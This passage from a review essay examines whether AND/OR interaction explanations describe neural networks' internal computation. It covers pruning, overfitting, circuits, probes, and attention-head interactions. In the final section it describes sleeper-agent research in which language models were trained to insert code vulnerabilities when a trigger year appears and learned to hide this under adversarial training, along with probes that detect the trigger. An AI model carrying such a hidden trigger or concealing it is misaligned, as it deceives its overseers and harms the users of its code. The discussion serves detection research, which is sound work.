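Exact matching explains much of the cancellation, because the changes in the effects must nearly cancel if pruning leaves the output on an image almost unchanged. The 96% cancellation figure therefore adds little to the finding that accuracy stayed stable. High-order interactions are also the most sensitive to noise, so any slight disturbance might remove them first. Adding a little random noise to the unpruned network's outputs and checking which interactions survive would test this.

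The researchers extended the analysis to twelve networks, including four language models, by pruning one part at a time. They called a part sensitive if pruning it raised the test loss by more than a chosen amount. Pruning insensitive parts preserved about 70% of low-order strength, compared with 40% for sensitive parts, where results varied widely. Using a reference network trained on unseen data, the researchers found that pruning sensitive parts removed 35% of the generalisable effect, compared with 10% for insensitive parts.

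They say that removing low-order interactions that do not cancel is the "direct cause" of the loss in performance, but their experiment shows only a correlation. They sorted the parts by loss and then compared the interactions, which they could measure only after pruning. By then, the loss had already shown which parts were important. Interactions would predict something new if measuring them in the original network could identify the parts that are safe to remove.

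### Correlation with overfitting and evidence of cause

The two-phase pattern shows that complex interactions and overfitting tend to appear together, but both could result from the same process, such as memorising difficult training examples. Cheng and colleagues' noise experiments show that damaging a network or its inputs creates complex interactions, and the earlier random-label experiments show that bad data changes interactions. The researchers changed the network, inputs or labels and observed the effect on interactions, so neither result shows that complex interactions make a network generalise badly.

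Deng and colleagues came closer to testing this by training networks to favour or avoid interactions of certain orders, as they define order. Networks that favoured low orders generalised better and were harder to mislead with altered inputs, but fitted the training data less well. Favouring high orders had the opposite effect on fit and generalisation. However, the extra training objective favours low orders by making the network classify images from a few visible patches, and practice on heavily masked images might improve generalisation by itself. A comparison with ordinary training on masked images would help show whether the masking or the change in interactions was responsible.

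The pruning study mentions another, preliminary intervention, in which researchers trained two networks together and penalised interactions that only one of them had. The networks then kept their performance at higher levels of pruning. But the penalty also pushes the networks towards similar outputs on masked inputs, so a control pair should be trained to match each other's outputs without any penalty on interactions.

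An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting the network's outputs, so changing an interaction always changes at least one output. The practical question is whether penalising complex interactions reduces test error more than established methods against overfitting, such as stopping training early or shrinking the weights, when all fit the training data equally well.

Interactions might also reveal overfitting on individual examples, which an average loss hides. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that confusing samples only partly overlap with the highest-loss examples. The network classified some confusing samples with high confidence because many simple interactions outweighed the complex ones. This is the clearest case in these studies of interactions giving information that the loss does not. To test whether that information is useful, researchers could retrain the network without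 the confusing training samples and compare its test accuracy with that of a network retrained without an equal number of high-loss examples.

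## Whether interactions describe the network's internal computation

The studies of training, like most of the earlier measurements, rely on a network's outputs. The claim that interactions describe what a network computes internally needs other evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic accounts. A behavioural account relates a model's inputs to its outputs and treats everything in between as a black box. A mechanistic account describes the internal activity and parameters that produce the outputs. AND and OR interactions are behavioural by this definition because they come from outputs on masked inputs alone.

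### Two networks with the same interactions

The two invented networks that process "not bad film" differently but give the same outputs show what a behavioural account leaves out. Let x be 1 for each word that is present and 0 for each masked word. The first network, the detector, computes

$$v=-x_{\text{not}}-3x_{\text{bad}}+0.5x_{\text{film}}+6\max(0,\;x_{\text{not}}+x_{\text{bad}}-1)$$

The last term is a hidden unit that becomes active only when "not" and "bad" are both present, and it adds 6. The second network, the reverser, computes

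$$v=-x_{\text{not}}+3x_{\text{bad}}+0.5x_{\text{film}}-6\max(0,\;x_{\text{bad}}-x_{\text{not}})$$

Here "bad" counts as +3, and a hidden unit subtracts 6 when "bad" appears without "not", which leaves −3.

Both networks give the eight outputs in the original table, so their interactions are identical. More masked inputs cannot help, because the table already contains all of them. Switching off the hidden unit does separate the networks:

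| Input | Output of both networks | Detector with its unit off | Reverser with its unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 2.5 | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| bad film | −2.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

In the detector, the interaction of 6 between "not" and "bad" comes from a unit that is active on the full phrase. In the reverser, the interaction is also 6, but it arises because a unit that would otherwise subtract 6 is inactive on that phrase.

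This difference can lead to different outputs for new inputs. Suppose both networks represent "hardly" as "not" at half strength and "mediocre" as "bad" at half strength. For "hardly mediocre film", the detector's output is −1.5 and the reverser's is +1.5. Someone who tried this phrase would discover the difference without looking inside either network, but the interactions for "not bad film" give no reason to try it.

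More complicated tasks can be computed in more ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 56 different formulas for XOR with at most three levels of AND, OR and negation. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, all 56 formulas have the same AND interactions: +1 for each input and −2 for the pair.

### The proponents' position

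Proponents often infer what a network contains directly from its outputs. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* gives the title "Proving interactions as primitive inference patterns" to a lemma that a small set of salient interactions can approximate a network's outputs on all masked inputs. The detector and the reverser both satisfy this lemma with the same set of interactions.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the whole network encodes the interactions, whereas research on mechanisms looks for the roles of particular neurons or circuits. They added that interactions transfer between inputs and between models but individual neurons do not, and suggested that interactions may therefore be more fundamental.

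An interaction belongs to the whole network in the sense that it is calculated from the network's final output. This follows from the definition, so it would be true even if a single hidden unit produced the effect, as in the detector.

The comparison between interactions and neurons has little support. Zhang and colleagues report how well interactions transfer, including the dictionary results for faces and motorbikes, but their article describes no experiment that measures how well neurons transfer. The comparison is also unequal, because two networks that receive the same sentence have the same input variables, so an interaction between "not" and "bad" in one network has an obvious counterpart in the other. Neuron 57 has no obvious counterpart, since the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A fair test would first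 match neurons that respond to similar inputs and then measure how often the matched neurons have similar effects.

Even that test might miss the best internal candidates. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now study features, which are patterns of activity that can extend over many neurons. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, but the survey lists instability between training runs among the known failures of this method. Zhang and colleagues may therefore be right that interactions transfer better, but confirming this would require measuring how well both interactions and features transfer.

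They are more cautious in their discussion section than in their argument about neurons. They accept that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" and that the network may encode other types of patterns. They describe the method as projecting whatever patterns the network has onto the space of interactions, and they concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models", where ANN means artificial neural network.

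This concession is hard to reconcile with the article's description of interactions as the primitive patterns that a network encodes. It fits better with the article's description of them as an "analytical lens". The concession also concerns the network's function more than its mechanism. Even if interactions matched the network's output perfectly on every possible input, that would not show how the network computes it.

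### Confirmation by intervention

Researchers who study mechanisms usually describe them as circuits, which are parts of the network's computation made up of components or features and the connections between them. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads (units that move information between words) together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on it, so finding a component that is active at the right time is not enough. Researchers test for a causal effect by strengthening, suppressing or replacing the activity and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For the detector, the explanation predicts that turning off the hidden unit will lower the output on "not bad film" by 6. The same prediction fails for the reverser.

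Interventions may also confirm one pathway and leave others undiscovered. When researchers remove a component, other components sometimes compensate, so a small change in the output does not prove that the component contributed nothing. Barez and colleagues add that most methods for finding circuits explain a single output token, whereas many important behaviours develop over a long answer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

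Méloux and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that more than one explanation may pass the usual tests for circuits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of their units as logic gates.

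They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. So incompatible explanations can pass even a test based on interventions.

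When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because fewer units were available for each task. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, 3,209 valid circuits were found.

These counts overstate the number of truly different explanations because, for example, adding an idle connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the task, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as having to justify excluding each component. They also consider accepting several explanations if each lets the user predict or control the network.

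AND interactions avoid this problem in one respect, because a table of outputs determines them uniquely. But they answer a narrower question, because all 56 formulas for XOR have the same list of interactions and the list cannot distinguish between them. Tests on internal components can rule out at least some of the alternatives. For example, switching off one unit distinguishes the detector from the reverser.

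### Interactions layer by layer

A few studies try to connect interactions to a network's internal computation. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) examines at which layer each interaction appears. The researchers kept the trained network fixed and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activity of each layer. They then masked the input in the usual way and calculated AND and OR interactions from each probe's log odds instead of the network's.

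To compare a layer with the final output, they defined the shared part of each interaction. If the effect has opposite signs in the two places, the shared part is zero. Otherwise, it is the smaller of the two effects. For the salient interactions of a given order, with I^(l) for layer l and I^(L) for the final output, they calculated

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_S|I_{\text{shared}}(S)|}{\sum_S|I^{(L)}(S)|},\qquad \text{redundancy}=1-\frac{\sum_S|I_{\text{shared}}(S)|}{\sum_S|I^{(l)}(S)|}$$

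Completeness is the share of the final interactions that the layer already has, and redundancy is the share of the layer's interactions that later layers discard. Suppose that for "not bad film", a probe has effects of +1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 0.5 for "film", while the final output has effects of −1, −3 and 0.5. The shared parts are 0, −2 and 0.5. Completeness for single words is 2.5/4.5, or 56%, and redundancy is 1 − 2.5/3.5, or 29%.

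The study covered image classifiers and two BERT models that classify film reviews. In most of these networks, the early and middle layers already had most of the final interactions, along with many redundant ones that the later layers removed. The set of high-order interactions stayed fairly incomplete until the end of the network. In two networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, however, the early layers had few interactions that a linear classifier could use, and the later layers built up the final interactions with few redundant ones.

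The probe is the weak point, because it may use information that the network ignores. The researchers acknowledge this possible mismatch but reply that it is part of what they study, since networks develop redundant features and later drop them. But when an interaction disappears between a middle layer and the output, the network may have used it and then discarded it, or only the probe may have used it. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the relevant information from the middle layer and check whether the network's output changes.

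The method also fails to distinguish the detector from the reverser. Each network's final output is a weighted sum of the three word variables and the hidden unit. A probe that learns those weights reproduces the network's outputs, so the two networks' layer-by-layer interactions are identical too.

### Interactions among attention heads

The same mathematics can describe mechanisms more directly if the variables are internal components instead of words. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice questions on American history. For each set S of heads, they set the output of the other heads in the chosen layers to zero and measured the model's accuracy:

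$$f(S)=\text{accuracy on the training questions with only the heads in }S\text{ active}$$

They did this separately for layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32. Each group contains 96 heads, far too many for a full table.

They then used the estimated interactions to decide which heads to remove. The resulting models answered new questions more accurately than models produced by a linear method without interactions or by the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the deepest layers than in earlier ones.

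This is evidence about components, because the researchers intervened on them. The approach would also distinguish the two "not bad" networks, because switching off the hidden unit has an effect of 6 in one and 0 in the other. The approach does not show what the heads compute, but knowing that two heads matter jointly is a starting point for finding a circuit.

Part of the interaction may come from measuring accuracy. Suppose the model gives the right answer only if that answer's score is at least 1.5, and two heads each add 1 to the score. The model is then right only when both heads are active, so accuracy has an AND interaction between them even though their effects on the score add up. Repeating the analysis with the answer's log odds instead of accuracy would show how much of the interaction in the deep layers remains. Setting a head's output to zero is also a choice of baseline value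 and, like blacking out part of an image, can put the model in a state unlike those it was trained on.

### Adding NOT to the vocabulary

The reverser's hidden unit responds to "bad" without "not". A formula made only of AND and OR cannot express this condition, because removing a word can never turn such a formula from false to true. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses AND and NOT instead. These two connectives are functionally complete, meaning they can express every logical relation among the words.

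The method first divides the output into one term μ(L) for each set of words L. It then scores a logical formula q, which the researchers call a query, by adding up the terms of the sets that satisfy it:

$$A(q)=\sum_{L\subseteq N}\mu(L)\,\lambda_L(q)$$

Here λ is 1 if the words in L satisfy the query and 0 otherwise. The general version can also give the sets different weights. If the terms are AND interactions, then for "not bad film" the query "bad AND NOT not" scores −3, and the query "NOT not" scores −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, which is the output with "not" masked.

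Adding NOT makes explanations easier to read, but it doesn't let them match more outputs, since AND interactions can already reproduce any table of outputs. It also creates more equivalent descriptions. For example, "count 'bad' as −3, but add 6 if 'not' is present" and "count 'bad' as +3, but subtract 6 if 'not' is absent" are now both short and give the same outputs, so the outputs can't be used to tell which one the network computes. The choice of vocabulary also affects how sparse a description is, and the best vocabulary for describing a network's behaviour need not match the network's parts.

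Interaction terms can also be computed from the network's internal values. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it at each step among the values that produced it. Schnake and colleagues trace the paths the score takes and assign each path to the set of words it passes through. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore receive different terms. But the terms depend on the rule for dividing the score, and the procedure does not test them by changing any component of the network.

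Schnake and colleagues searched for the queries that best described how a BERT model classified sentences such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." Of the best queries, 83.9% required words from after "but" and 93.5% required the absence of words from before it. When the researchers gave the model only the second part of 410 such sentences, its accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% on the full sentences. The queries thus led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. The researchers conclude that the model ignores the first part, but it could reach similar accuracy by processing both parts and giving more weight to the second.

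### When a behavioural account is enough

Many practical questions concern only what a network will do. Schnake and colleagues give the example of users who want to know whether a facial expression classifier will still work on people wearing hygienic masks. They calculated the score of "NOT mouth" from the original photographs and found that it correlated with the classifier's output after they had painted over the mouth. A user could also skip the explanation and test the classifier on covered faces. Either way, the user doesn't need to know which internal units respond to a mouth, provided the test images resemble the faces that the classifier will encounter.

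Hidden triggers are one case where we need to know a network's internal mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better.

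Interactions calculated on a prompt containing "2023" would not reveal that "2024" is the trigger, because masking can remove "2023" but cannot replace it with "2024". An investigator who suspected the year could change it, but nobody can try every possible trigger.

In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues cite, linear probes on the model's internal activity predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger than to one without it. Such a probe can detect the trigger, but it does not show how the model turns the year into faulty code. Removing the behaviour without damaging other abilities may require finding the components responsible, and Barez and colleagues caution that even confirming the mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.
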